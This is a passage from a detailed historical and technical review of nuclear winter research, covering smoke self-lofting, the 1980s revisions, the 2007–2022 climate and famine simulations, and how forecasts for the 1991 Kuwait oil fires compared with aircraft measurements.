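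Turco and colleagues also count the stabilisation of the smoke as a confirmed prediction of the original theory. They had argued for it in 1983 from physical reasoning and similar events in nature, though their model could not produce it. The Los Alamos runs were a real test of that argument, because rain in the simulations could have removed the smoke before it stabilised. But the runs were themselves calculations, and nobody had yet observed this effect in a large smoke cloud.

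### What the lifting depends on

Several parts of this account don't depend on information about nuclear war. Thermodynamics determines the heating rate from the absorbed power and the mass of air. Rising air cools according to the gas laws and gravity, and radiative transfer determines how dark it is below the smoke for a known optical depth. The effect of the season comes mostly from astronomy. At 50 degrees north, sunlight averages about 100 watts per square metre in January, less than a quarter of July's average, so even a perfectly black layer could barely reach the heating in the worked example.

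The share of soot in the smoke has to come from measurements of fires. Early studies assumed that the smoke was 10 to 20% soot, and their smoke absorbed 20 to 30% as much light per gram as pure soot does. If the Los Alamos smoke was similar, its 170 Tg absorbed as much light as 35 to 50 Tg of pure soot, so that figure is not directly comparable with those from later studies that count only black carbon. The National Academies call the proportion of black carbon to other organic material a key unknown. Some recent simulations assume pure black carbon, which rises very fast. However, smoke from Australian wildfires also rose high into the stratosphere in 2020, with only about 2.5% black carbon.

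The amount of smoke affects how much it lifts as well as how dark it gets. In the Los Alamos model, very small amounts behaved like the material that absorbed no sunlight, and rain soon removed them. The surviving share grew with the amount up to about 170 Tg, then levelled off and fell a little. Shading may help explain this, because soot at the top of a very thick cloud blocks sunlight from the soot below. Cheung and colleagues found a similar increase among smaller amounts. When they doubled the black carbon from 12 to 24 Tg, the peak amount above roughly 15 kilometres rose from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg. So an error in estimating the amount of smoke also causes an error in estimating how long it lasts. Jones and Malone expected a tenth of the smoke to cause only small temperature changes for a few weeks.

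They also thought that lofting made the starting height less important than earlier researchers had supposed. Their July runs support this, since about the same share of smoke survived from both starting layers, but in the January runs three times as much survived from the deep layer as from the low one. More recent work cited by the National Academies found that fires whose plumes reached only 2 to 4 kilometres had negligible climate effects, and that simulations of smoke in the stratosphere were most sensitive to the starting height. The July result probably holds for a very large amount of smoke under a strong sun. With less smoke or less sun, how high the fires carry the smoke can determine whether rain removes it.

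How readily rain removes soot depends partly on chemistry. Fresh soot repels water, so cloud droplets form on it less easily than on other smoke. In one set of experiments, droplets formed on 25 to 75% of wood-smoke particles but on only about 1% of soot particles from kerosene. Soot becomes easier to wash out as it collects sulphates and other substances from the air. In 1983, Turco and colleagues assumed that rain over the fires would immediately remove 25 to 50% of the smoke from cities. By 1990 they thought 10 to 25% of the soot was more reasonable, and still listed this removal among the quantities that needed more research.

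*Smoke Scavenging by Atmospheric Ozone as a Possible Factor*, by deHaas, Fristrom and colleagues, examined whether reactions with ozone could remove soot even above the rain. According to Turco and colleagues, later laboratory work found the reaction too slow to shorten the soot's lifetime to less than a year or two. The harder problem was estimating how much smoke rain would remove in the first few days. The Los Alamos model treated this removal in a very simplified way, and the smallest area it could resolve was about the size of New Mexico, far larger than a burning city and the rain cloud above it.

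## The "nuclear autumn" revision, 1984 to 1990

The TTAPS study made a rough correction for the oceans, and its model had no winds or seasons. Three-dimensional models included all three, and their land cooled less on average. Covey, Schneider and Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), later traced where the heat in their 1984 simulations went. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), a review for the US Air Force, reports that warm air from the oceans travelled well inland above the surface and that turbulence mixed it down to the ground.

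Part of this warming may have been an error. Robert Cess and his co-workers set up a different model to imitate NCAR's assumptions, and its land cooled by about 7 °C more than in NCAR's model. This was most likely because NCAR's model mixed much more heat downwards, which had already worried Covey's group.

### Oceans, seasons and missing physics

By 1985 Starley Thompson's model at NCAR, like the one at Los Alamos, let winds carry the smoke and sunlight heat it. Muench and colleagues compare how much land between 30 and 60 degrees north cooled in the two models in the first two weeks or so after a July war:

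| Smoke (Tg) | Los Alamos | NCAR |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 °C | 14 °C |
| 170 to 180 | 20 °C | 23 °C |
| 500 to 540 | 30 °C | 26 °C |

TTAPS had calculated a temperature drop of 30 to 35 °C from about 225 Tg of smoke. Muench and colleagues think land generally stayed warmer in the Los Alamos model than in NCAR's because rain in the Los Alamos model removed some of the smoke.

Both models still left things out, and researchers used simpler, faster models to find out which omissions mattered. In a one-column model at NCAR, half a gram of smoke above each square metre cooled the ground by about 32 °C, and a layer of dust above the smoke increased this to 40 °C. Letting the smoke absorb and emit infrared reduced the cooling by about 7 °C. The smoke's height mattered more: Levi and Rothman report that the cooling shrank from 32 to 22 °C when the smoke thinned with height, so that most of it lay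 in the lowest few kilometres. Water vapour and carbon dioxide above low smoke send some of the smoke's heat back to the ground.

The global models also used a constant daytime average for sunlight instead of the sun's daily rise and fall. Cess found that this let too little light reach the ground, only 41 watts per square metre instead of 55 at an absorption optical depth of 0.9. Leaving out the light that smoke scatters caused an error about half as large in the opposite direction. Some corrections therefore made the cooling milder and others made it stronger.

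The season of the war made a bigger difference than any of them. At an optical depth of 1, the average cooling is 13 °C in July but only a few degrees in winter, when there is little sunlight to lose. Turco and colleagues take the normal land temperature to be 25 °C in summer and 13 °C in spring and autumn. The July cooling would leave the land at 12 °C, almost exactly their figure for autumn. The cooling after a spring war would be only slightly smaller and, starting from 13 °C, would bring the average close to freezing. The name "nuclear autumn", given to the milder results, therefore fits a war in July much better than one in April.

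### Thompson and Schneider's reappraisal

Thompson and Schneider (1986) presented the new results in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had published his threshold. Both had worked on the 1984 NCAR simulations, so they were revising their own field's estimates. They wrote that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". They rejected both the threshold and Sagan's suggestion that a nuclear war might cause human extinction.

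Their temperatures were well above freezing. In February 1986 Schneider told a meeting at NASA's Ames laboratory that after a severe 6,500-megaton war, July temperatures in the middle of the United States might stay above 50 °F (10 °C). This account comes from a hostile source, Seitz's *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), but the figure is close to what other models gave for a moderate amount of smoke.

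The result depended partly on how high Thompson and Schneider placed the smoke. Its median starting height was 2.8 kilometres, compared with 4.5 to 6.5 in the other starting profiles that Turco and colleagues examine and 4 to 6 in a later study of burning cities. In July simulations, 25 to 40% of the smoke was not removed by rain when it started at the lower height, and up to 60% when it started higher. Someone who accepted all of the NCAR physics could still have expected a colder and longer outcome by assuming that the smoke started higher.

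Thompson and Schneider still thought the danger was real, as the podcast Skeptoid points out in reply to people who cite their work as debunking nuclear winter. Later simulations showed why even a war that caused milder cooling could be disastrous. Turco and colleagues report that July rainfall over land between 30 and 70 degrees north fell by about 75%, with little variation across optical depths from 0.3 to 3. The Asian summer monsoon failed in most of the simulations, so a farmer in India could lose a harvest to drought even if the average cooling were only 5 °C. In preliminary calculations, heated smoke also pushed ozone out of the northern stratosphere and nitrogen oxides destroyed some of what remained, reducing ozone there by 40 to 50% within 20 days.

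### What happened to the threshold

The 1985 simulations did not support Sagan's estimate that severe effects began at about 100 Tg of smoke, with only minor effects below that. Land cooled by 10 to 14 °C at 60 Tg, and the effects did not jump between 60 and 170 Tg. In a separate Livermore simulation, about 15 Tg cooled a few places by a few degrees. The effects grew steadily with the amount of smoke, though in the NCAR runs they grew more slowly at large amounts.

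By 1990 Sagan and his co-authors were themselves describing cooling that increased gradually with the amount of soot. In their review, absorption optical depths of 0.3, 1 and 3 produce average July coolings of about 5, 13 and 22 °C. Each rough tripling of the soot adds 8 or 9 °C of cooling, so a government could not count on any arsenal size being safe.

They kept a related claim, that a small share of the world's explosive power could do great harm if it hit the right targets. They still thought that 100 megatons on city centres could produce an optical depth of about 1. They added that a few megatons could produce about the same optical depth by destroying two-thirds of the world's oil refining capacity, which was concentrated at as few as 200 sites. Their own table gives somewhat lower values for oil fires, 0.54 if half of the world's main oil stocks burn and 0.81 if smaller stores are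 included.

### Critics and committees

Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, argued in *Nature* in 1984 that the uncertainties about smoke and weather were too large to support an apocalyptic conclusion. Critics in 1986 focused more on the researchers' conduct. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in the same journal that nuclear winter research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens, also of MIT, called it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Rathjens chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, so support for nuclear weapons is unlikely to explain his view.

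Russell Seitz, then a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made the longest case against TTAPS. He mocked the planet in the TTAPS model as a "bone-dry billiard ball" and compared the calculation to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads. The comparison is poor because a single tail would end the run, while errors in a chain of estimates can go in either direction and may partly cancel.

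Seitz also accused TTAPS of leaning towards the worst case for dozens of numbers. By contrast, scientists at the four research centres that Muench and colleagues visited in March 1984 agreed that researchers had been responsible and had chosen middle values when they had to guess. One of the four centres was NASA Ames, where Toon worked, so this was not a fully independent check. Seitz has a stronger case on the 100-megaton war, for which TTAPS had changed several inputs in ways that increased the smoke. He also complained, fairly, that the *Science* paper referred readers to 136 pages of supporting data "in preparation". Without those details, outsiders could not easily check the smoke estimate, the weakest part of the calculation.

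He also objected that the campaign had paid a public relations firm an $80,000 retainer before outside scientists met to review the work. The payment is a reason to distrust the publicity, but it doesn't affect how much sunlight soot absorbs. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, wrote more broadly that people used nuclear winter results to promote particular positions on nuclear weapons, while most of the scientists involved tried to present their science as separate from politics.

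Official assessments were less alarming. The US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, set up a committee of 18 scientists led by George Carrier of Harvard. Its report, dated 1985, used a baseline of 180 Tg of smoke, with a range from 20 to 650 Tg. The international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) published two volumes in 1985 and 1986. The volumes describe a search for a "middle ground" between minimum and worst cases. *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) summarises both reports as finding that a nuclear winter was a "clear possibility".

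The SCOPE volume on the atmosphere is a less independent assessment than its international origin suggests, because its six authors included Turco and Ackerman of TTAPS, and Crutzen, whose 1982 article had started the research. To SCOPE's credit, its later scenarios gave optical depths of 0.3, 1 and 3 without assigning them probabilities, so readers could see how much remained unknown.

By the end of the decade, people were drawing opposite conclusions from the same research. In 1989 The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* reported that the theory had returned in a milder form. Thomas Malone complained in a letter to the magazine that the scientific question had already been resolved, and that the United Nations had accepted a report on it without dissent in 1988. Robert Erlich disputed this in another letter. That September, McKie wrote in a newspaper article, *Nuclear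 winter theory gets new lease of life*, that the idea had been "thoroughly debunked" before its return.

### The 1990 ledger

In January 1990 the five TTAPS authors went back over their old inputs in *Science*. The main changes were these:

| Input | 1983 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Timber in buildings | Early estimates | A half to a third of the early estimates |
| Soot per unit of fuel burned | About 0.5% | About 2% |
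| Share that rain removes at once | 25 to 50% of city smoke | 10 to 25% of soot |
| Forests and other vegetation | 39% of the smoke | 0.4% of the soot |

The timber figure fell because researchers counted more carefully. Turco and colleagues multiplied annual production of sawn wood by a 40-year lifetime and estimated that the world's buildings held about 9,000 Tg. Two other estimates for the developed world were 6,300 and 12,600 Tg. The figures for oil and plastics hardly changed.

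The soot estimate rose because of results from laboratory fires. Small, well-ventilated wood fires turned at most 0.4% of their fuel into soot, but piles of about 100 kilograms with a restricted air supply turned up to 3% into soot. The paper used 1% for wood in burning cities, which was a judgement about how city fires compare with these test fires. Using 0.4% instead would lower the total soot from 105 to 81 Tg. The paper's figures for oil, plastics and asphalt roofing were 6 to 10%, so these materials produced three-fifths of the soot although they made up less than a fifth of the fuel.

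The change to the rain estimate had better evidence behind it, though the studies disagreed. In 1986 Turco still thought it reasonable that black rain would immediately remove 30 to 50% of the smoke. Muench's group simulated storm clouds above burning cities and found that in most cases rain removed less than 5%. Livermore scientists found that it might remove up to 60%, but they had assumed that soot attracts water, whereas fresh soot repels it.

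Forest fires, the subject of Crutzen and Birks's original calculation, almost disappeared from later smoke estimates. A study of the vegetation around military targets found 10 to 100 times less fuel than earlier researchers had assumed. The SCOPE report questioned some of the study's assumptions and raised its estimate about tenfold, but in 1990 Turco and colleagues used the study's lower figure.

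From these inputs they calculated how dark it would get. Fires emit 105 Tg of soot, rain removes 20% of it, and the rest spreads evenly over the northern hemisphere, which has an area of 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres:

soot above each square metre = 105 × 10¹² g × 0.8 ÷ (2.55 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 0.33 g

Each gram absorbs as much light as an opaque screen of 7 square metres, so

τ = 0.33 × 7 ≈ 2.3

With the sun at a typical angle, less than 2% of its light would get through the smoke. If every input takes its lowest plausible value, the optical depth is 0.24 and the ground loses about 35% of its sunlight. If every input takes its highest plausible value, the optical depth is 10.4, about 43 times as high, and almost no sunlight reaches the ground.

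### Did the changes cancel out?

Turco and colleagues concluded that their adjustments had been "mutually compensating" and had changed the predicted effects by no more than a factor of 2. Eleven days later the *New York Times* reported the same work under the headline *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*. Browne (1990) wrote that the five scientists now acknowledged they had overestimated the severity.

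The changes did not cancel out for soot. According to a note in the paper, the earlier estimates were 2 to 3 times too high for fuel, about 5 times too low for soot per unit of fuel, and about 2 times too high for removal by rain. (The paper's table implies a factor of 4 instead of 5, since 105 Tg of soot is 2.1% of the 5,075 Tg of fuel.) Multiplying these corrections gives between 1.5 and 4 times as much soot as before. The optical depth rose from about 1.4 to 2.3, so a nuclear war would darken the sky more than previously estimated.

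The inputs that Levi and Rothman list for 1983 do not quite fit the 1990 paper's account. They imply that about 4,600 Tg of fuel burned in cities, so the estimate had not fallen by 1990, when the paper's table gave about 4,900 Tg. The 1990 paper cut the timber inventory, but it now assumed that half of all the timber, plastic and roofing in NATO and the Warsaw Pact would burn. Most of the offset came from a lower estimate of how strongly soot absorbs light. The 1983 figures were 2 square metres per gram of smoke, with soot making up at most a fifth of the smoke. That implies at least 10 square metres per gram of soot, compared with 7 in 1990.

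The claim holds up better for temperature. Turco and colleagues halve the cooling in one-column models to allow for the oceans, which turns the 1983 drop of 30 to 35 °C into 15 to 17 °C. The three-dimensional results suggest a July cooling of about 16 °C at the 1983 optical depth of 1.4. But the 1983 model used sunlight averaged over the year, and smoke cools the most in July. The starting temperatures also differ, so a drop of 16 °C takes an annual average of 13 °C down to −3 °C, but a July average of 25 °C down to only 9 °C.

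Browne was therefore right about the temperatures of −15 to −25 °C that had made the theory famous. Nobody now expected them as an average for real continents in summer. But the estimated average cooling had changed much less than those temperatures suggest, as Turco and his colleagues said, and parts of the continental interiors still froze in most of the July simulations. The new estimate was within a factor of 2 of the old one, which only weakly confirms the old result because the plausible optical depths differ by a factor of 43. Turco and his colleagues listed the soot from very large fires among the quantities that needed more research, and they called the uncertainty about which targets would burn "irreducible".

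## The return of nuclear winter modelling, 2006 to 2022

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped when the Cold War ended. In the 2000s Toon and Turco, two of the five TTAPS authors, began to study the effects of a war between countries with small nuclear arsenals. Alan Robock of Rutgers University writes in *South Asian Threat?*, an article for *Scientific American*, that their rough calculations showed such a large effect on the climate that they looked for a climate modeller. Robock was already working with Luke Oman, a doctoral student who studied volcanic eruptions, and Georgiy Stenchikov, who had co-written the first Soviet simulation.

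They used ModelE, a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. Its atmosphere had 23 levels and reached 80 kilometres, and its ocean had currents and sea ice. Their simulations covered ten years, whereas most earlier three-dimensional simulations of nuclear war had covered 40 days or less, and the longest had covered a year and a half.

### A war with 100 small bombs

In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007), Toon, Turco and colleagues estimated how much smoke a war would produce if two countries each exploded 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's most crowded districts. They found no surveys of flammable material in Indian or Pakistani cities, so they estimated it from population density. They divided all the flammable material in the developed world in 1980 by its population,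 which gave about 11 tonnes per person. They assumed that all of it would burn and that 1.6% of its weight would remain in the air as soot after the first rain.

Fifty fires of 13 square kilometres each cover 650 square kilometres. For the most crowded parts of Indian cities, the method gives 350 kilograms of fuel per square metre, so

soot = 650 km² × 350 kg per m² × 0.016 ≈ 3.6 Tg

The corresponding figure for Pakistan is 2.9 Tg, for a total of about 6.5 Tg for both countries. The fuel estimate for India is nearly three times the 120 kilograms that the method gives for American city centres. Toon and colleagues thought that city dwellers in developing countries might have only a third to a half as much flammable material each, but did not apply this correction to the figures for individual countries. The correction would lower the total to between 2 and 3.3 Tg.

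Robock's group took a range of 1 to 5 Tg from this work, used 5 Tg in its main simulation, and called that choice "conservative". The figure is lower than the uncorrected total, but it is the top of the range. Toon and colleagues also assumed that all the fuel burns and that rain removes only 20% of the soot, and they describe both assumptions as upper limits. Other researchers later disputed the 5 Tg figure.

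The bombs have a combined yield of only 1.5 megatons. Toon and colleagues calculated that small bombs make about 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as the large weapons in earlier studies, because large weapons also burn thinly populated suburbs. The 100-megaton case of 1983 relied on similar reasoning.

Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, put the 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere over Pakistan on 15 May and ran the model three times, each with different starting weather. The three runs gave similar results. The Earth's surface was on average 1.25 °C colder than normal for several years and still 0.5 °C colder after ten. Rain and snowfall decreased by about 10%. By comparison, the disruption after the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which ruined harvests in Europe and New England, lasted about a year.

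When the group reduced the soot to 1 Tg, the changes in temperature and rainfall after a year were about a fifth as large. When it instead started 5 Tg of soot only 1 to 2 kilometres above the ground, rain removed half of it within 15 days and sunlight lifted the other half into the stratosphere. That result may not hold in other models or at latitudes without strong sunlight all year.

### A superpower war over ten years

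In a companion paper, Robock and colleagues returned to the war that researchers had studied in the 1980s. They simulated the effects of spreading either 50 or 150 Tg of smoke over the United States and Russia during one week in May. With 150 Tg, the global average surface temperature stayed 7 to 8 °C below normal for years and was still about 4 °C below after a decade. For comparison, the Earth was about 5 °C colder than today at the depth of the last ice age. Summers were more than 20 °C colder across large areas of North America and more than 30 °C colder across much of Eurasia. The daily minimum temperature stayed below freezing for over a year in Iowa and over two years in Ukraine. Global precipitation fell by 45%, partly because the land became too cold to drive the summer monsoons.

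The 50 Tg case had about half the effect. The authors did not think it would be cold enough to call a nuclear "winter", but they expected severe consequences for farming.

In their 2007 paper, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov did not recalculate how much smoke a war would produce. They wrote that this was the greatest uncertainty, but that new estimates were beyond the paper's scope. They chose 150 Tg because it was in the middle of the 1990 review's range of 20 to 290 Tg, and equated it with the use of the world's entire arsenal, then about 5,000 megatons. The new simulations therefore revised the estimate of how long the cold would last after a given amount of smoke, but provided no new evidence that a war would produce that much.

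The evidence for the smoke's starting height was also weak. The authors cited measurements of forest-fire smoke in the stratosphere. For burning cities, they cited Jack London's report on the San Francisco fire of 1906 and *Slaughterhouse-Five*, Kurt Vonnegut's novel about the bombing of Dresden, but neither writer measured how high the smoke rose.

### Why a taller model made the winter longer

Air in the lowest part of the stratosphere outside the tropics can move sideways into the tropical troposphere, where rain washes out any smoke it carries. Toon and colleagues expect smoke that enters this layer to disappear within a few months, while smoke above about 18 kilometres stays in the stratosphere much longer. Volcanic sulphate mostly collects just above the tropopause and has an e-folding time of about a year.

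Older three-dimensional models had atmospheres that ended at 32 kilometres or lower, so self-lofting soot could not reach the upper stratosphere. In ModelE, the soot rose close to the top of the stratosphere. Its e-folding time was 4.6 years for 150 Tg, compared with about one year reported by Turco and colleagues in 1990. The ocean prolonged the cold further because it warms slowly after sunlight returns.

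This revision was reasonable. The older models had low ceilings because 1980s computers were limited, and no one had argued that smoke would stop rising at 32 kilometres. Robock's group also checked ModelE against volcanic eruptions. In the model, volcanic sulphate had an e-folding time of 12 months in the stratosphere, which agrees with observations. This is a fair test of how the model moves and removes particles in the lower stratosphere, but not of the long rise that keeps soot in the atmosphere for so long, because sulphate hardly lifts itself.

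In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) simulated the India–Pakistan war again with a model that added atmospheric chemistry. Its atmospheric component, WACCM4, came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research and reached 140 kilometres. Rain removed 28% of the 5 Tg of soot early on, but the rest had an e-folding time of 8.4 years, compared with 6 in ModelE. The higher ceiling may explain part of this difference. The cold surface also weakened the rising air in the tropics and slowed the circulation that carries particles out of the stratosphere. In the simulation, surface temperatures stayed below normal for more than 25 years.

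### The same tonnage of different soot

The simulations are harder to compare than their tonnages suggest. In the 5 Tg case, Robock's group assumed pure soot that absorbed 6.2 square metres' worth of light per gram. In the 50 and 150 Tg cases they assumed a mixture of soot, other smoke and dust that absorbed only 2.0. Multiplying teragrams by square metres per gram gives the total absorbing area in millions of square kilometres (the Earth's surface is about 510 million):

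| Simulation | Mass (Tg) | Absorption (m² per g) | Absorbing area (million km²) | E-folding time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, regional war | 1 | 6.2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Robock and colleagues, regional war | 5 | 6.2 | 31 | 6 |
| Robock and colleagues, superpower war | 50 | 2.0 | 100 | 5.5 |
| Robock and colleagues, superpower war | 150 | 2.0 | 300 | 4.6 |
| Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* | 150 | 5.5 | 820 | 3.5 |

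The 50 Tg of smoke weighed ten times as much as the 5 Tg of soot but absorbed only about three times as much light, and it cooled the Earth about three times as much. The 1990 review's central estimate was that 84 Tg of soot would remain after rain. At 7 square metres per gram, that soot would have a total absorbing area of nearly 590 million square kilometres. By this measure, the 150 Tg simulation of 2007 was milder than the review's central case, despite its larger mass.

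The smoke's e-folding time rises and then falls as its mass grows, because very small amounts do not climb as high and very large amounts shade their own lower layers. Robock and colleagues wrote in the superpower paper that their assumptions about the smoke affected the size of the climate response but not its timescale. The claim about timescale holds roughly between 5 and 150 Tg, but the 1 Tg run in their other paper shows that it fails for smaller amounts.

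Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case in WACCM4 and let the soot particles stick together. In ModelE the particles had kept a radius of 0.1 micrometres. Robock's group had also tried 0.3 micrometres, found that the e-folding time fell from 4.6 to 4.0 years, and concluded that clumping would matter little. In the new simulation the average radius passed 1 micrometre within about two years, and the soot fell out faster. After ten years less than 2 Tg remained in the air, compared with 19 Tg in ModelE. The team, which included Robock and Toon, thus revised the duration downward.

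The two models' temperatures nevertheless stayed close for the first 18 months. WACCM4 was then 1 to 2 °C colder until about the fifth year, and warmer than ModelE from the seventh. Coupe and colleagues present this as two different models producing similar results, but the inputs also differed. Their 150 Tg of smoke was pure soot, which absorbed 2.7 times as much light as the 2007 mixture. WACCM4's surface cooled less than ModelE's for a given loss of sunlight, which partly offset the greater absorption. With the 2007 smoke, WACCM4 would probably have shown less cooling than ModelE did. *New Nuclear Winter Simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model 4*, a conference presentation by Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2018), reported a preliminary run that cooled slightly less than ModelE.

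By then, Toon, Robock and Turco had separately calculated in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008) that 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each would put 180 Tg of pure soot into the air. Coupe and colleagues rounded this down to 150 Tg to match the earlier simulation. The 150 Tg figure therefore referred to mixed smoke in 2007 and to pure soot in 2019.

### From cooling to famine

The duration of a nuclear winter matters most for food. The 1986 SCOPE volume on agriculture assumed a single year without harvests and concluded that most people would starve. Robock and colleagues argued that their results extended the period without harvests by many years.

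In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues published estimates in *Nature Food* of the famine that could follow a nuclear war. They used simulated climates for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and models of crops and fisheries to calculate how much food each country could produce if international trade stopped. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The figure of 2 billion assumes larger arsenals than in the war with 100 small bombs, and at least 37 Tg of soot. For 5 Tg, they estimated that about 255 million people would be without food. These numbers depend on every earlier estimate in the chain, and also on how governments would ration food and whether farmers would switch crops.

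Scouras and colleagues list this paper among many studies that came out of a grant to Robock and Toon from the American funder Open Philanthropy. The famine research therefore shares people and soot estimates with the climate research and can't be an independent check on it.

### Predictions that observers could check

The revived models made predictions that researchers could test without a war. If the models are right, smoke that reaches the stratosphere from any fire should warm the surrounding air and keep climbing for weeks after the fire has gone out. Smoke with more soot should climb faster. Satellites can measure how long and how fast the smoke climbs, and how fast it then disappears. The editors' summary of an article by Robock and Toon says that volcanic eruptions and forest-fire smoke already "provide confidence that the models are correct". Forest-fire smoke is the more relevant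 evidence, though it contains far less soot than the models assume for smoke from burning cities.

Toon and colleagues also predicted in 2007 that stratospheric soot would cause substantial ozone loss, which ModelE could not calculate. Mills and colleagues later found losses of 20 to 50% over populated areas. Their result shows that the prediction follows from known chemistry, but it came from another simulation rather than from observations of the atmosphere.

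The city fires of the Second World War are little help in testing the theory. Toon and colleagues estimated that the five largest, including Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima, put at most 5% as much smoke into the stratosphere as their hypothetical war would. Spread around the globe, that smoke would have had an optical depth of 0.0035, too low for the instruments of the time to detect. If so, the lack of any record of stratospheric smoke from those fires is not evidence for or against the theory.

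Repeating the simulations tests only part of the argument. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists seven studies from 2007 to 2019, four of which used versions of the climate model WACCM. Only two let the soot particles stick together. All seven include a simulation that starts with 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, so their agreement about the cooling can't show whether a war would put that much there. Toon and colleagues suggested more direct tests, including surveys of flammable material in the cities of developing countries and studies of how much smoke is removed by rain above large fires.

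## Two tests in real smoke: Kuwait in 1991 and the great wildfires of 2017 to 2020

Large fires have twice tested the idea that sunlight lifts sooty smoke. Early in 1991, some of the scientists who had proposed the nuclear winter theory warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might darken much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and soon washed out. In August 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere and rose another 11 kilometres, as the models of the 1980s implied it would. The Kuwaiti wells emitted more soot in two days than the British Columbia plume contained.

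### The forecasts of January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and announced that autumn that it was prepared to set fire to all 363 of Kuwait's productive oil wells. On 22 January 1991, during the Gulf War, the first wells burned and Sagan appeared on the American television programme *Nightline*. He said that the effects would be "very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, and that crop failures and starvation seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia and perhaps for a significant part of the northern hemisphere (quoted in Zimmer 1992).

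The Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), an opinion article from the following week, explains the comparison with Tambora. The volcano put far more particles into the air, and at greater heights, but they were transparent. Soot is so dark that a large Kuwaiti smoke cloud would let through about as much sunlight as Tambora's cloud did. The smoke might cover all of South Asia and perhaps 20 to 40% of the northern hemisphere, and one night of frost could destroy the rice crop. The article acknowledges that none of this was certain, but calls the danger likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

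Crutzen expected that several hundred wells burning for a hundred days could cover half the northern hemisphere with smoke, according to the socialist magazine Against the Current (1991). John Birks, his 1982 co-author, made the forecast that is easiest to check. Roylance (1991), in *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*, reports that Birks thought significant climatic effects would require 300 to 500 burning wells. They would burn 2 million barrels of oil a day and put a million tonnes of soot into the air in a month, after which rain would remove soot as fast as the fires supplied it. Birks expected temperatures to fall below freezing wherever the patchy clouds lingered for several days.

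Turco's forecast was milder. He calculated that a significant amount of smoke might reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and that the Middle East might cool by as much as 5 degrees on average (presumably Fahrenheit, or about 3 °C). A layer of smoke too thin to notice would spread over the hemisphere. Like Sagan, he worried mainly about the monsoon, which depends on the Tibetan plateau warming each summer. A couple of degrees of cooling there might stop the rains.

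Other scientists expected the global effects to be small. According to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament, the defence secretary placed a note by the British Meteorological Office in the House of Commons Library on 17 January. The Office thought the smoke would have little effect on global temperature but might cool the ground locally and so reduce the monsoon rain in places. *Against the Current* quoted the part about local cooling and rain as confirmation that Indian harvests were in danger, while a news item in *Science*, *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, cited the Office as evidence against a nuclear winter. MacCracken's group at Livermore also expected small global effects, and he compared the worst plausible cloud to the air at Los Angeles airport on a bad day.

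In a January report for the Pentagon, the Californian consulting firm Pacific-Sierra Research also dismissed the likelihood of climate change but warned of "massive and unprecedented pollution". The Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops* describes the report and quotes the atmospheric chemist Sherwood Rowland, who said that most scientists did not expect worldwide effects.

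Some sceptics based a mild forecast on a premise that turned out to be false. Oil experts in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded* argued that the wells were too scattered for Iraq to sabotage them all. In late February the retreating Iraqi army damaged or destroyed 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries and set 610 of them alight.

Turco later complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out". That fairly describes Sagan's two minutes on *Nightline*, but the contingencies can't excuse the failed forecasts, because the fires exceeded the conditions they had set. Birks's conditions were 300 to 500 wells burning 2 million barrels a day for several months. More than 500 wells burned, they consumed more than twice as much oil a day, and crews didn't put out the last fire until 6 November.

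### What the aircraft measured

Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington and Lawrence Radke of NCAR flew two research aircraft through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June 1991. In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, published in *Science* the next year, they calculated from the carbon in the plume that 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day. The fires gave off about 12,000 tonnes of fine particles a day, including 3,400 tonnes of soot.

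At that rate a month of burning produces about 0.1 million tonnes of soot. Birks had forecast ten times as much from less than half as much oil. His forecast works out to 17 kilograms of soot per barrel, more than 20 times the measured 0.7, and this was its largest numerical error. A British team that flew in March reported 17,500 tonnes of soot a day, but Hobbs and Radke point out that the team had counted all the particles as soot, when about 40% of their mass was salt and sulphate.

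The aircraft never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, even after the smoke had travelled 1,600 kilometres in two days, and most of it was well below that height. The stratosphere over the Gulf begins at about 13 kilometres. Zimmer writes that the smoke particles mixed with water, although forecasters had expected oily soot to repel it. Hobbs and Radke likewise found that most of the particles could seed cloud droplets, so they expected clouds and rain to remove the smoke within days.

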